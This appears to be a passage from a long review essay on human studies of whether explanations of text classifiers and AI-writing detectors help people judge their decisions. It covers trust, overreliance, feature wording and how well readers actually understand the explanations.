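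In a third experiment, Lai and colleagues compared the simple word-based classifier with BERT, a neural network that classified 91% of the reviews correctly. People made better decisions with training and explanations from the simpler classifier, even though BERT was more accurate. So a developer who switches to a more accurate classifier could cause users to make worse decisions.

### Task, format or sample size?

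The studies differ in too many ways for any single comparison to explain why some found a benefit, but four report accuracy in a form that can be roughly compared. In the film and medical studies, the researchers chose the texts so that the classifier would be right on half of them.

| Texts | People alone | Classifier alone | People who saw the decision | People who also saw an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
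| Toxic comments (four bands) | 54.4% | 38% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Film plots | not tested | 50% | 57.7% | 60.4% |
| Medical abstracts | not tested | 50% | 60.0% | 63.1% (with confidence values) |
| Hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87% | 61.9% | 72.5% |

Small samples can explain the different results for films and medical abstracts, but not the whole pattern. The experiments with hotel reviews and toxic comments both had 80 people in each group, yet the first found a gain of almost 11 points and the second found no gain.

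The relative accuracy of people and classifiers explains much more. The large gain came from the only task in the table where the classifier was far more accurate than people, so agreeing with it more often raised their accuracy. Where at least half of the classifier's decisions were wrong, explanations raised accuracy by about three points or not at all. Those smaller gains are better evidence of improved judgement, because people could not have produced them just by agreeing more often.

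This does not explain why highlighting helped with films and not with toxic comments. The format may have mattered, since a whole sentence shows how the author used a word. But the radiology explanations seem to have helped people recover from some wrong answers, even though they named only single words and short phrases. And in the toxicity experiment, highlighted passages did no better than single words.

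The more important difference may be whether the evidence looks wrong when the decision is wrong. The word "left" is an absurd reason to call an ear abnormal, and an insurance agent is a poor reason to call a film a crime story. But a swear word in a harmless comment still looks like a reasonable sign of toxicity, and "my" in a hotel review looks equally irrelevant whether the classifier is right or wrong. This account fits the results, but these experiments were not designed to test it. A proper test would sort the classifier's errors in advance by how strange their explanations look, then check whether people more often reject the errors with strange explanations.

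If the account is correct, document statistics will seldom help a lay user catch an error. Average sentence length and the share of first-person words are much more like "my" in a hotel review than "left" in a radiology report, because they seem just as plausible, or just as meaningless, when the detector wrongly flags a student's work. There may be exceptions, such as when a detector counts bibliography entries as very long sentences. A teacher who saw this would have good reason to reject its decision.

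A teacher who looks only at flagged essays is also likely to see many wrong decisions, even from an accurate detector. Suppose that 5 of 100 essays are AI-written and the detector catches all of them. If it wrongly flags human essays at the rate NOTAI.AI did in testing, about one in nineteen, it will also flag five essays by honest students. It will then have classified 95 of the 100 essays correctly, but half of its flags will be wrong. The teacher is in the same position as the participants who judged film plots, so agreeing with the detector more often would not show that the teacher was judging better. If explanations changed the teacher's habits as in the invented example at the start, the teacher would accept four of the five wrong flags instead of three.

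## Surveys and experiments on trust and acceptance

Asking people whether they trust a decision is easier than testing whether they judge it correctly, and many researchers measure only trust. Some have surveyed students who had their own essays graded by a program, a situation much like that of the student with the flagged essay. Others have asked people to review a classifier's decisions about strangers' texts.

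### Students who expected a better grade

An automated essay scoring system works much like a text classifier, except that it assigns a grade. Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*, tested two explanations of such a system, based partly on what students had said they needed: a written global explanation and a statement of the system's accuracy. Neither affected students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade itself had a large influence, especially how far it was from the grade the student had estimated.

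An accuracy statement does not mention any features of the writing. A global explanation can name some features but does not give their values for the student's own essay. Students might still respond to a statement about their own sentences.

An average over all students can also hide an effect on disappointed students. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people on an online course who graded their own essays and one another's. An algorithm then adjusted the peer grades to allow for harsh, lenient or careless graders. The explanations covered this adjustment, not the writing. One group read only that the grade came from their peers. Another read a short account of the adjustment, and a third also saw each peer's grade and how the algorithm had changed it. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

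| What students saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Account of the adjustment | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Account and individual grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed students trusted the system less, except when they had read only the short account. Kizilcec explains this with procedural justice theory, which holds that people can accept a bad outcome if they think the procedure was fair. The individual grades may have confused students or drawn their attention back to the outcome.

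These results come from only 30 to 39 people per explanation. The gap also closed partly because satisfied students who read the account trusted the system about half a point less than those who saw only the grade. Kizilcec found no real effect on satisfied students, so that difference may be due to chance. If it is, some of the narrowing of the gap is too. The account described "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", so it can't have reassured many students by helping them understand the method. They probably took it to mean that somebody had corrected for unfair graders.

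In *Explain AI-Based Essay Scorings without XAI*, an experiment with 245 students at a German university, Hartmann and Hobert (2023) found that visual elements made automated essay scores easier to understand and therefore more trustworthy, even with little accompanying information. Combining the visual elements with more detail about the AI risked overloading students. The gain came from ordinary interface design, which can make wrong scores look as trustworthy as correct ones.

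*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* (2026) reports that disclosing the SHAP mechanism significantly raised learners' subjective trust in essay scores from a large language model. The effect did not depend on learners' computational thinking, roughly the skill of breaking a problem into steps a computer could carry out. The result does not show whether explanations that cite words earn more trust than those that cite document statistics.

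### Emails about hockey and baseball

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to imagine sorting their boss's emails into "hockey" and "baseball" with the help of a text classifier. The classifier was right on 76.5% of test emails in one experiment, with 178 participants, and on 94.4% in the other, with 180. Each person reviewed its decisions on 20 emails, of which the weaker classifier got five wrong and the stronger one got two wrong.

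Half the participants saw word-weight explanations that highlighted the three most influential words without showing scores. Some participants could also give feedback, either by correcting the label or by suggesting three better words. The table shows how many agreed, at least slightly, that they would trust the classifier. Each percentage is based on about 30 people.

| Classifier | Feedback allowed | No explanation | Highlighted words |
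|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | None | 57% | 30% |
| Weaker | Correct the label | 73% | 38% |
| Weaker | Suggest words | 77% | 45% |
| Stronger | None | 90% | 73% |
| Stronger | Correct the label | 70% | 77% |
| Stronger | Suggest words | 63% | 83% |

Explanations lowered trust in the weaker classifier by about the same amount whether or not people could give feedback. Trust was lowest among people who saw explanations but could not give feedback. For the stronger classifier, the effect of explanations depended on the kind of feedback. The only significant difference between two groups was that, among people who saw no explanation, those who had to suggest words trusted the classifier less.

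The lower trust in the weaker classifier was at least partly reasonable. It had learned from only 16 emails, and 77% of the words participants suggested were not among its top three. People who see a classifier relying on odd words have reason to expect more mistakes. However, the program highlighted the words that best separated the two sports, regardless of which sport they indicated, so it could highlight a word typical of baseball in an email classified as hockey. Some of the distrust may therefore have been due to the highlighting. Readers would probably find document statistics odd less often.

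Giving feedback raised participants' trust in the weaker classifier before the feedback had changed the classifier. Smith-Renner and colleagues had told participants that they would use the corrections to update it later. When the researchers did this after the study, average accuracy rose to about 84% with corrected labels and 86% with suggested words. But even among the 60 participants who could not give the weaker classifier feedback, 53% predicted that it would now correctly label an email it had already got wrong. One participant in the other experiment thought the classifier learned from experience as "the machine gains consciousness". People with such beliefs may trust a classifier because they wrongly think it is learning from its mistakes.

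### Less trust in words, more in behaviour

People's questionnaire answers can also differ from their behavior. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) measured both in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. Participants first sorted 15 tweets into offensive and not offensive on their own, then sorted the same tweets again with a classifier's decisions on the screen. Each of the 286 people in the analysis saw one of three classifiers. Its decisions came with four highlighted words that had influenced it, four highlighted random words, or no highlighting.

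The table gives average trust scores from a 19-item questionnaire. Higher scores mean more trust.

| Classifier's accuracy | No highlighting | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy had the greatest effect on reported trust. Highlighting words never raised trust, and it lowered trust in the most accurate classifier even when the highlighted words were the right ones. For the classifier with intermediate accuracy, only highlighting random words reduced trust.

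Participants' other ratings also seem to have followed accuracy. The 3% classifier was a copy of the best classifier, but trained on reversed labels, so it always gave the opposite answer and was exactly as predictable. Yet without highlighting, participants rated its predictability at 2.1 and the best classifier's at 3.2. Someone who calls a classifier unpredictable may only mean that it is often wrong.

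Papenmeier and colleagues measured trust in behaviour by counting how often people switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one. With the best classifier, people did so in 6% of possible cases when no words were highlighted, 17% when random words were highlighted and 36% when influential words were highlighted. People who saw the faithful explanation reported less trust in the classifier than those who saw none, but switched to its wrong answers more often. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people may go along with a decision that comes with a reason, without thinking much about the reason, and become more critical when a questionnaire makes them reflect.

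The 36% figure is uncertain because the best classifier made only about one mistake per person. Each group had about 32 people, so 36% represents roughly 11 of them, compared with two in the group without highlighting. For the middle classifier, which made more mistakes, the figures were between 11% and 13% regardless of the highlighting. Papenmeier and colleagues say this measure needs further testing.

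They also conclude that a good explanation can't mislead users into trusting a bad classifier. But their bad classifier was wrong on 97% of tweets, and hardly anyone would trust that. A more realistic danger is an accurate AI detector that wrongly flags one essay and gives a plausible reason.

### Experts who found reasons for wrong decisions

Open-ended questions can show how such a reason persuades someone. Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2018), in *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects*, studied a classifier that sorts Swedish news articles into "politics" and "social issues". To explain the classifier's decisions, their program removed each word in turn and recorded how the classifier's probabilities changed.

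The 24 non-experts in this study came from a Facebook group for adults who consider themselves particularly gifted. They sorted 28 influential words into the two classes, and the majority chose the same class as the program for 22 of them. Most did not think that "light" or "Japan" suggested politics, although the program counted both as signs of politics. The study did not test persuasion, because the participants never saw an article or a decision.

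The signs of persuasion come from six experts, three senior media researchers and three employees of a media company. Each judged six articles with the important words highlighted and listed. The classifier was right about two of the articles, wrong about two, and uncertain about the other two, for which the experts saw the words but no decision. According to Löfström and colleagues, the experts sometimes questioned the wrong decisions but often ended up agreeing with them because they found support among the listed words.

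When the classifier was wrong, the experts chose its class in 5 of 12 judgments. This is weak evidence that the explanations persuaded them, because no expert judged these articles without an explanation and the articles were hard to classify. On the two uncertain articles, where there was no classifier decision to influence them, the experts agreed with the original human coders in only 3 of 12 judgments. The experts' written reasons are better evidence. One expert found a wrong decision understandable because of a single word, the title of a local government official.

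If media researchers can find support for a wrong decision in a list of words, a teacher could presumably do the same with a list of document statistics. A teacher who already suspects a student may find long sentences suspicious, but could have found short ones equally suspicious. None of these studies tested this.

### When more trust is a good result

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) say that the goal should be an appropriate level of trust, rather than a high or low one. People should follow accurate outputs and reject inaccurate ones. An average trust rating can't show whether they do.

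Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time and users rate their trust in every decision at 4 out of 7. One explanation raises every rating to 5. Another raises the ratings to 5 when the classifier is right and lowers them to 2 when it is wrong. The first explanation would score higher in a trust survey, with an average of 5.0 compared with 4.4, although only the second helps users find the mistakes.

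To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to include wrong decisions and ask about trust in each decision separately. Hunsicker and colleagues nearly did this in a study in which 218 people rated six job applicants. Participants read each applicant's CV and saw a suitability score from an AI system, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the others. They trusted the system less when its scores were inaccurate. The analysis suggests this was because those scores violated their expectations, but Hunsicker and colleagues chose this version of the analysis only while writing the paper.

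Half the participants also saw explanations of the scores. The explanations made little difference when a score was accurate, but when a score was too low, participants who saw them gave ratings closer to it, which is a form of overreliance. The experiment concerned applicants' suitability, not their writing style, so it provides little evidence about document statistics. Participants also had a CV to check each score against, while a teacher may have only the essay.

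The same applies to people whose own writing is judged. Someone who gets a lower grade than expected may have overestimated their essay, and a good explanation might rightly persuade them to accept the grade. But an explanation that makes a wrongly flagged student trust the detector more does harm, even if it would count as a success in a survey.

### What it takes to contest a decision

Papenmeier (2019), in *Trust in automated decision making*, the master's thesis behind the tweet experiment, argues that people should be able to investigate whether an automated system has judged them adequately. Löfström and colleagues ask whether an explanation should make users accept a decision or let them inspect and correct it. These aims can conflict, and the essay-grading studies measured something closer to acceptance.

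To contest the flag, the student would need to check the detector's numbers, find out how often it flags human writing, and produce evidence from outside the essay, such as earlier drafts. This would help only if someone with the authority to overturn the decision were willing to look at it.

Participants in Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments rated the importance of being able to correct the classifier at 6.4 and 6.3 out of 7. But their feedback would only have improved the classifier's later decisions. That is not enough for an accused student, who needs someone to change the decision already made.

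An explanation can even receive a higher trust rating when it is less useful for judging a decision. In Kizilcec's experiment, the short account seemed to restore disappointed students' trust but gave them nothing to check. Trust among these students was lowest when the explanation showed every peer's grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it, which is the information a student would need to argue that one grader had been unfair.

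Researchers could test whether explanations help people contest decisions by giving participants both correct and incorrect decisions about their own writing and recording which ones they dispute, on what grounds, and whether an independent reviewer accepts those grounds. A useful explanation would lead to more successful challenges to incorrect decisions without prompting many objections to correct ones.

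## Why educated readers still struggle

Many of the people who misread explanations in these studies had university degrees, and some were studying computer science. They struggled partly because the explanations leave out information that even a careful reader can't supply, and partly because of how people read them. Researchers have tested some of these causes, though hardly ever with document statistics, and the others are plausible but untested.

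### Numbers without a normal range

A student who reads "Your sentences average 26 words" can't tell whether 26 is high. Specialists' figures have the same problem. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that scores 0.66 on F1, a performance measure that runs from 0 to 1. Whether 0.66 is good depends on how many classes there are, how common each one is, how hard the task has been in the past and how serious each kind of mistake is.

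Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two classifiers that sort items into two equally common classes. One is right 52.4% of the time and the other 26.7%. The second is more useful, because reversing all its answers would make them right 73.3% of the time. The first is hardly better than tossing a coin, but a novice would choose it.

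To interpret document statistics such as article length, readers also need to know which texts the classifier learned from. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024) uses two collections of French-language articles from Belgium. On the website of the broadcaster RTBF, news articles average 360 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and opinion articles 705. In the newspaper *Le Soir*, the averages are 480 and 859. An article of 600 tokens is closer to the average opinion article at RTBF but closer to the average news article at *Le Soir*. A journalist who knew one outlet well could still misjudge typical article lengths at the other.

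The importance of a normal range is still a proposal, because none of these researchers compared how readers used a statistic with and without one. The nearest evidence comes from Anonymouth, whose users saw such ranges, but no comparison group worked without them.

### Correlations where readers expect reasons

Broniatowski also reviews research on how people understand stories. Causes are among the most important things readers infer from a text, and readers follow a story more easily if they can work out which events caused which. By analogy, Broniatowski expects a coherent causal account to help people understand an AI system's output.

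Some decisions can be explained this way. In one of Broniatowski's examples, a program recommends rejecting someone who wants to rent a home, mainly because the applicant has no rental history. A landlord can explain that there is no evidence yet that this person pays on time. The applicant may think this is unfair, but can understand the reason and knows what would help next time. The flagged student gets no such reason, since the detector treats long sentences as a sign of AI writing only because the AI-written essays in its training data tended to have them.

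People seem to look for reasons and invent them if necessary. The PersonalityInsights user who was puzzled by "a" and "one" assumed that psychologists knew the reason, and most of the engineering students who studied fake hotel reviews made up their own reasons. Qu and colleagues' experiment with words like "problems" comes closest to testing this, but it concerned single words. Nobody has tested whether people make up similar explanations for average sentence length.

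Readers may also start with a wrong assumption about how the program decides. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that people who see no explanation expect an AI system to decide as they would. They developed this theory for saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an input. If it also holds for AI detectors, a teacher who judges essays by their arguments will expect the detector to do something similar, and may read an explanation such as "long sentences" as a comment on the quality of the writing.

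### Misleading category names

Readers can easily mistake the name of a word category for a reason. LIWC counts "mad" as an anger word whatever it means in context. If a 600-word essay about mad cow disease names the disease 12 times, that word alone gives it 2% for anger, and a reader who sees "Anger: 2%" will probably think the writer was angry. The word "celebrate" also adds to the scores for positive emotion and achievement, even in "We had nothing to celebrate."

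LIWC's makers are right that random errors matter less in longer texts, but a miscounted word that belongs to the topic recurs throughout. An essay on mad cow disease that was ten times as long could easily repeat "mad" often enough to have the same 2%.

Even when a category counts the right words, its name doesn't show what it adds to the classifier. Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, examined this with classifiers that label people as depressed or not from recorded speech. They used five collections of English or Chinese recordings, each with 52 to 275 participants. The classifiers already used numerical summaries that neural networks produced from the recordings, and one version also used summaries of the transcripts.

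Yeh and colleagues added LIWC counts to these features and measured how much the classifiers improved. They then replaced the real counts with three substitutes: mathematical blends of the categories, in which no number stood for a named category; somebody else's counts for each participant; and values drawn at random from those in the data. If LIWC's categories give the classifier useful information about a person, the real counts should improve it more than the second and third substitutes do.

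The table shows how much better or worse the classifiers did with the real counts than with each alternative. Scores are F1 averaged over the two classes.

| Alternative to the real LIWC counts | Speech and transcript features | Speech features trained to reflect meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No LIWC counts | +0.002 | −0.008 |
| Blended categories | +0.009 | +0.024 |
| Another participant's counts | +0.008 | −0.001 |
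| Random values | +0.006 | −0.003 |

None of the eight differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but this alone means little because, with only five collections, the test could never have produced a p-value below 0.0625. The size of the differences is more informative. When Yeh and colleagues gave participants somebody else's transcript summaries, the score differed by 0.082, ten times the largest difference they found by swapping LIWC counts. The largest number in the table, 0.024, is not evidence for the named categories either, because a stranger's counts did as well as the real ones in the same column. This suggests that the blending itself probably did some harm.

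Yeh and colleagues conclude that there is limited evidence that LIWC consistently improves classifiers of this kind. They do not claim that LIWC is uninformative about depression, and a classifier with no other features might well depend on it. But a classifier can also give weight to LIWC categories that hardly improve its accuracy. An explanation would then list "negative emotion" as a contribution, and the reader could not tell that the classifier would have done about as well without it.

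The study also shows that the meaning of a category can change with the situation. Earlier researchers had linked depression with frequent use of "I" and "my", but Yeh and colleagues found no stable pattern across the five collections. They suggest that interviews and psychiatric consultations may limit how freely people refer to themselves. A patient who is asked about sleep has to use "I" in the answer, whatever their state of mind, while a student whose school discourages "I" in essays will use it less. In both cases, a label like "self-focus" partly describes what the person was asked to do.

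Yeh and colleagues studied classifiers and their features but did not show readers any explanations, so researchers still need to test how often people take LIWC's category names at face value.

### Equally good classifiers with different explanations

The explanation for a classifier's decision can depend on chance, although readers naturally assume that each decision has only one explanation. Bogaert and colleagues found this when they trained CamemBERT, a French neural language model, to tell news articles from opinion articles. They repeated the training 200 times with the same texts and settings, changing only the random numbers used in training, which determine, among other things, the order of the texts.

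The resulting classifiers were between 93.1% and 96.6% accurate. Bogaert and colleagues took the 100 best, whose accuracy differed by no more than chance could explain, and produced word-weight explanations for two short news passages. They compared the explanations from half of these classifiers with those from the other half. The correlation was 0.15 for one passage and 0.42 for the other, on a scale where 1 means identical explanations and 0 means no relationship.

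All three classifiers were right about a passage on a parliamentary motion, but they relied on different words. Two gave most weight to punctuation, quotation marks and conjunctions, and the third to nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". A reader would conclude from either of the first two explanations that the classifier responds to style, and from the third that it responds to topic.

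Bogaert and colleagues raise the possibility that some of this variation comes from the explanation method, since a list of word weights may be too simple to represent what a large neural network does. They measured the correlations on only two passages, with one explanation method. They did not ask anyone to read the explanations, so it is unknown whether the differences confuse people or whether people would find each version equally convincing.

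The comparison classifier is a logistic regression with 19 linguistic features. Most are document statistics, such as the share of adjectives, negation words, numbers or first-person words. Training this classifier always produces the same weights, so a given text always gets the same explanation. But it is less accurate, especially on articles from a newspaper it had not seen in training.

| Classifier | RTBF articles | *Le Soir* articles |
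|---|---|---|
| CamemBERT, best run | 96.6% | 90.5% |
| 19 linguistic features | 88.9% | 76.8% |
| 28 linguistic features | 89.6% | 80.6% |

The nine extra features in the last row came from studying which words CamemBERT relied on. They include the proportions of quoting verbs and of discourse markers like "in short".

This stability is a real but limited advantage for document statistics. It comes from logistic regression, which has a single best solution for a given set of texts. A neural network trained on the same 19 features could lack it. New training texts can also change the weights, as they did in Shan and colleagues' detector, so the student could still get the same verdict for a different reason after the developer updates the detector.

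Bogaert and colleagues also lost part of the explanation by presenting it as highlighted words. Although the explanation was perfectly stable, highlighting could not show two of the 19 features, average word length and lexical diversity, because they describe the whole article.

### People who think they understand

Many readers don't notice gaps that they could otherwise ask about. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked 149 online participants to imagine checking comments that an AI system had classified as toxic or non-toxic. Participants had 20 minutes to review as many of 100 comments as they could. For each comment, they saw the ten most influential words highlighted and a bar chart of LIME word weights. They could correct the label or change the weights.

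Afterwards, participants rated their understanding of the system from 1 to 5 and answered 12 questions about it, such as how it made predictions and what it would predict from given words. Their ratings had almost no correlation with their scores (0.014). With 149 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.17, so the ratings were at best a very poor guide to their scores.

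The result is striking, though the two measures covered slightly different things. Some questions were about using the interface, such as how to add a word, so a participant could have understood the word weights well and still lost points. A single five-point rating is also crude, which tends to weaken any correlation.

Trust rose slightly with how well people thought they understood the system (a correlation of 0.20) but had no relationship with how well they actually understood it (0.03). People who find an explanation clear may therefore trust the system a little more even if they have misunderstood it. The explanations in this study were word weights. Document statistics could produce the same false confidence, because they use familiar terms such as "sentence", but nobody has compared the two.

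### Trust in bare numbers

Numbers can impress people who don't understand them. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, showed videos of three simulated robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they described them. The first gave reasons in everyday language. The second only announced each move, such as "I will move right". The third displayed a row of unlabeled numbers.

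The numbers were the program's estimates of how good each possible move was, though participants were not told this. The program always chose the move with the highest estimate, but the estimates did not show why one move was better than another.

The study included 96 students on a university AI course and 53 online workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. Both groups had unwarranted faith in the numbers. The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet ranked it as more intelligent. Several assumed that a sound algorithm must be behind the numbers. Some believed they could use the numbers to diagnose faults, although they couldn't yet say what the numbers meant.

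The online workers preferred the robot that announced its moves for every quality except intelligence, on which they had no clear preference. Some of them found the numbers impressive because they couldn't understand them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

People with technical training therefore still trusted numbers too much, and their training may have given them an extra reason to do so. But the groups differed in more than training, since one was a university class and the other was made up of paid online workers. Participants also ranked the robots against one another rather than deciding whether a particular move was right. And a robot's unlabelled estimates are harder to interpret than "average sentence length: 26 words", which has a name and a unit. The name may make the figure less mysterious, or it may make it look more scientific.

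### Keeping the gist and losing the figures

Fuzzy-trace theory is a more general psychological account of how people read numbers. It holds that people form several mental representations of the same information at once. One is verbatim and contains the exact figure. The others are gists, which are simple versions of what the figure means to the reader. People prefer to decide using the simplest gist that separates their options. For example, they may only need to distinguish "some risk" from "no risk". If both options carry some risk, they compare "more" with "less", and they turn to exact figures only when that fails too.

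A good gist requires background knowledge. In Broniatowski's example, an expert who sees that a classifier has 52.4% accuracy thinks "no better than guessing", while a novice has only the figure or a wrong gist. Similarly, a linguist who knows how essays vary might take "26 words" to mean "rather long, but nothing unusual", while the student might take it to mean "long sentences look like AI".

That sentence is easy to remember, but it leaves out almost everything in the original table: the average for comparison, the other features and the fact that the weights belong to one classifier. NOTAI.AI's users also can't safely apply a rule like this from one result to the next. If people remember only such gists, that would help explain why explanations seldom improved their predictions for new texts. But too many cues or poor explanations would have the same effect, and we can't tell from the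 prediction tests which of these causes was responsible.

Broniatowski draws on decades of experiments on memory and on medical and other risky decisions. The evidence from AI systems is much more limited. Gleaves and colleagues asked people to try out programs that build prediction models automatically, then fill in a long questionnaire. In the analysis, statements about making sense of the results formed a separate group from statements about explaining how the program had produced them, and the two groups were only moderately correlated (0.33). This fits the theory's distinction between meaning and mechanism, but it is a weak test because the researchers measured what people said about the programs, not what they remembered.

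*Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger test, in which medical students and doctors would use a model that advises on antibiotics. Some would see its exact workings and others an account of the gist, and all would then judge eight imaginary patients. The researchers expect that people with a poor grasp of the gist will defer to the model more, even when it is wrong. Their presentation contains hypotheses and a design but no results. The gist theory also remains a proposal for explanations based on document statistics.

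### Explanations that people barely read

All these accounts depend on people reading the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) also assumed that people would read it, but found that this assumption was wrong. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, credits, family background and unpaid fees. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw which facts had influenced the AI, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or written text.

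In the second round of the study, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, to check for careless participants. Of those who saw this explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction, although all of them had passed an ordinary attention check. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

Laziness alone does not explain why participants struggled. Those who took less than two seconds over their final choice were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on the harder cases. The hidden message was also in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was correct and the AI agreed, and Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid it too well. Still, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with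 them as when it disagreed, so they seem to have looked for an explanation mainly when the suggestion surprised them.

This habit is unfortunate for someone checking an AI detector. A teacher who already suspects a student will not be surprised by the flag, and so may hardly look at the reasons for it. That teacher is the most likely to miss an error such as the detector counting the bibliography as several very long sentences.

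Reading for longer did not improve people's judgement much either. People spent the most time on written explanations, and these persuaded them most often. The table shows how often people gave up their first choice when the AI disagreed with it.

| Explanation and reader | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
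| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People without AI experience followed the written explanations almost as readily when the AI was wrong as when it was right. With written explanations, people with experience rejected more wrong suggestions, but also more correct ones. With bar charts, they were no better at rejecting wrong suggestions than people without experience. Spillner and colleagues did not test the differences between these figures, so the details may not hold up in a larger study.

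Like lists of document statistics, the explanations named a few facts that counted for or against a prediction, though the task did not involve text. There is no obvious reason why people would read "average sentence length" more carefully than "credits in the first semester".

### Does education or numeracy help?

In studies so far, knowledge of machine learning changes how people respond to explanations but doesn't reliably help them read explanations better. In the study of flagged comments, previous experience with AI was unrelated to participants' scores on the 12 questions, but hardly anyone had much experience, so the study can't show what real expertise would do. Ehsan and colleagues' AI students read too much into the numbers. Spillner and colleagues' experienced participants were more sceptical in general but spent about as much time on the explanations as the others did. In another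 study, 36 computer-science students showed no clear gain when they had to predict AI detectors' decisions from word weights.

Nimmo and colleagues found that older participants and those more open to new ideas scored lower, though they warn that short personality tests like theirs do not measure openness very reliably. A 30-year difference in age corresponded to a difference of 1.5 to 2 points out of 15. Age, openness and the other personality traits together explained only about 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, though they did not analyse education.

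Numeracy is a more promising explanation, because readers need some skill with numbers to see why 26 words might be unremarkable when essays vary widely. In Gleaves and colleagues' study, people who did well on tests of numeracy and cognitive reflection (the habit of questioning the first answer that comes to mind) were more likely to say they could make sense of a program's results. How they rated their own data-science expertise made no difference.

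However, only 38 people took part in that analysis. It combined the numeracy and reflection tests into a single score, so either skill could have been responsible. The researchers also relied on people's own reports of whether the results made sense to them, and Nimmo and colleagues have shown that such reports can be unreliable. Adding a short numeracy test to a study with real comprehension questions would be easy and would give a much more useful answer.

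Of all the reader characteristics, least is known about general education. Nimmo and colleagues cite earlier work in which educational background affected which explanations people preferred and how much they trusted them, but preferring or trusting an explanation is different from understanding it. Most of the samples are also poorly suited to the question, because researchers can't see what difference university makes if nearly all participants have attended. Of the 28 people who told Gleaves and colleagues about their education, 25 had at least a four-year degree. The PersonalityInsights users came from a technology company's Facebook group, and everyone who tried Anonymouth had a degree or was working on one.

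These samples show that a degree is not enough to make such explanations clear, but education may still make a difference. Readers who left school early might do much worse with averages and percentages. They might also be more willing to answer that they can't tell, which was often the correct answer in Xuan and colleagues' experiment. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people with very different levels of schooling, measure their reading and numeracy separately, and ask them all the same questions about the same statistics. The study should include teenagers, since many of the students whose essays a detector might flag have not finished school.

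## Tests of clearer features and plainer wording

Developers can choose which features a classifier uses and how the explanation presents them, though not how numerate or educated its readers are. Researchers have tried to improve both the features and their presentation. None of the studies below showed readers document statistics, and only one, on political news, involved classifying text. Most of the others involved predictions from tables of facts, which resemble document statistics in that each case has a value for every feature.

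### Asking people which features they understand

People who don't know what "lexical diversity" means can't learn much from an explanation that cites it. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to find features that people don't understand before building the classifier. The scale has two questionnaires. One has eight statements about a numerical feature, such as a credit score, and the other has nine about a feature with categories, such as the type of loan. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the feature's score is the average rating.

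The statements form two groups, or factors. People who agree with one statement in a group tend to agree with the rest. In the first group, the questionnaire for numerical features has five statements. People say whether they understand the units, can tell a high value from a low one, know what the feature measures, know what it represents and could easily find a definition. The questionnaire for categorical features has six statements in this group, including one about how easy it is to understand how the categories were assessed. The second group has the same three statements in both questionnaires: the feature should help predict the outcome, it is important for the outcome, and its influence is fair.

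To develop the scale, Rossberg and colleagues drafted statements from earlier research, interviewed six experts, held two focus groups with five lay people in total, and ran a pilot study with 89 people. Then 1,440 online participants each rated three of nine features from hiring, medicine and lending, such as a personality score, body mass index and debt. The researchers used half of the participants' answers to cut the draft down to the final statements. In the other half, the statements fell into the same two groups, and treating them as a single group fitted the answers much worse.

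This validation shows that the statements belong together, but not that people who give a feature a high score understand it. Nobody asked participants what body mass index measures or whether a particular credit score is high. This matters because Nimmo and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well people thought they understood a classifier and how well they answered questions about it.

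The overall score also combines understanding with approval. Suppose people know exactly what "share of first-person words" means but think it a poor reason to accuse anyone. They might give the five statements about understanding an average of 4.6 and the other three an average of 2.5, for an overall score of 3.8. Lexical diversity could also score 3.8, with averages of 3.7 and 4.0, if people found it vaguer but fairer. A developer who looked only at the overall scores would treat the two features alike, although a definition might help with lexical diversity and would not address the objection to first-person words.

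An early draft of the questionnaires included a statement about knowing how a change in the feature would affect the outcome. The final questionnaires omit this statement, so a feature can score well even if people don't know in which direction it affects the outcome.

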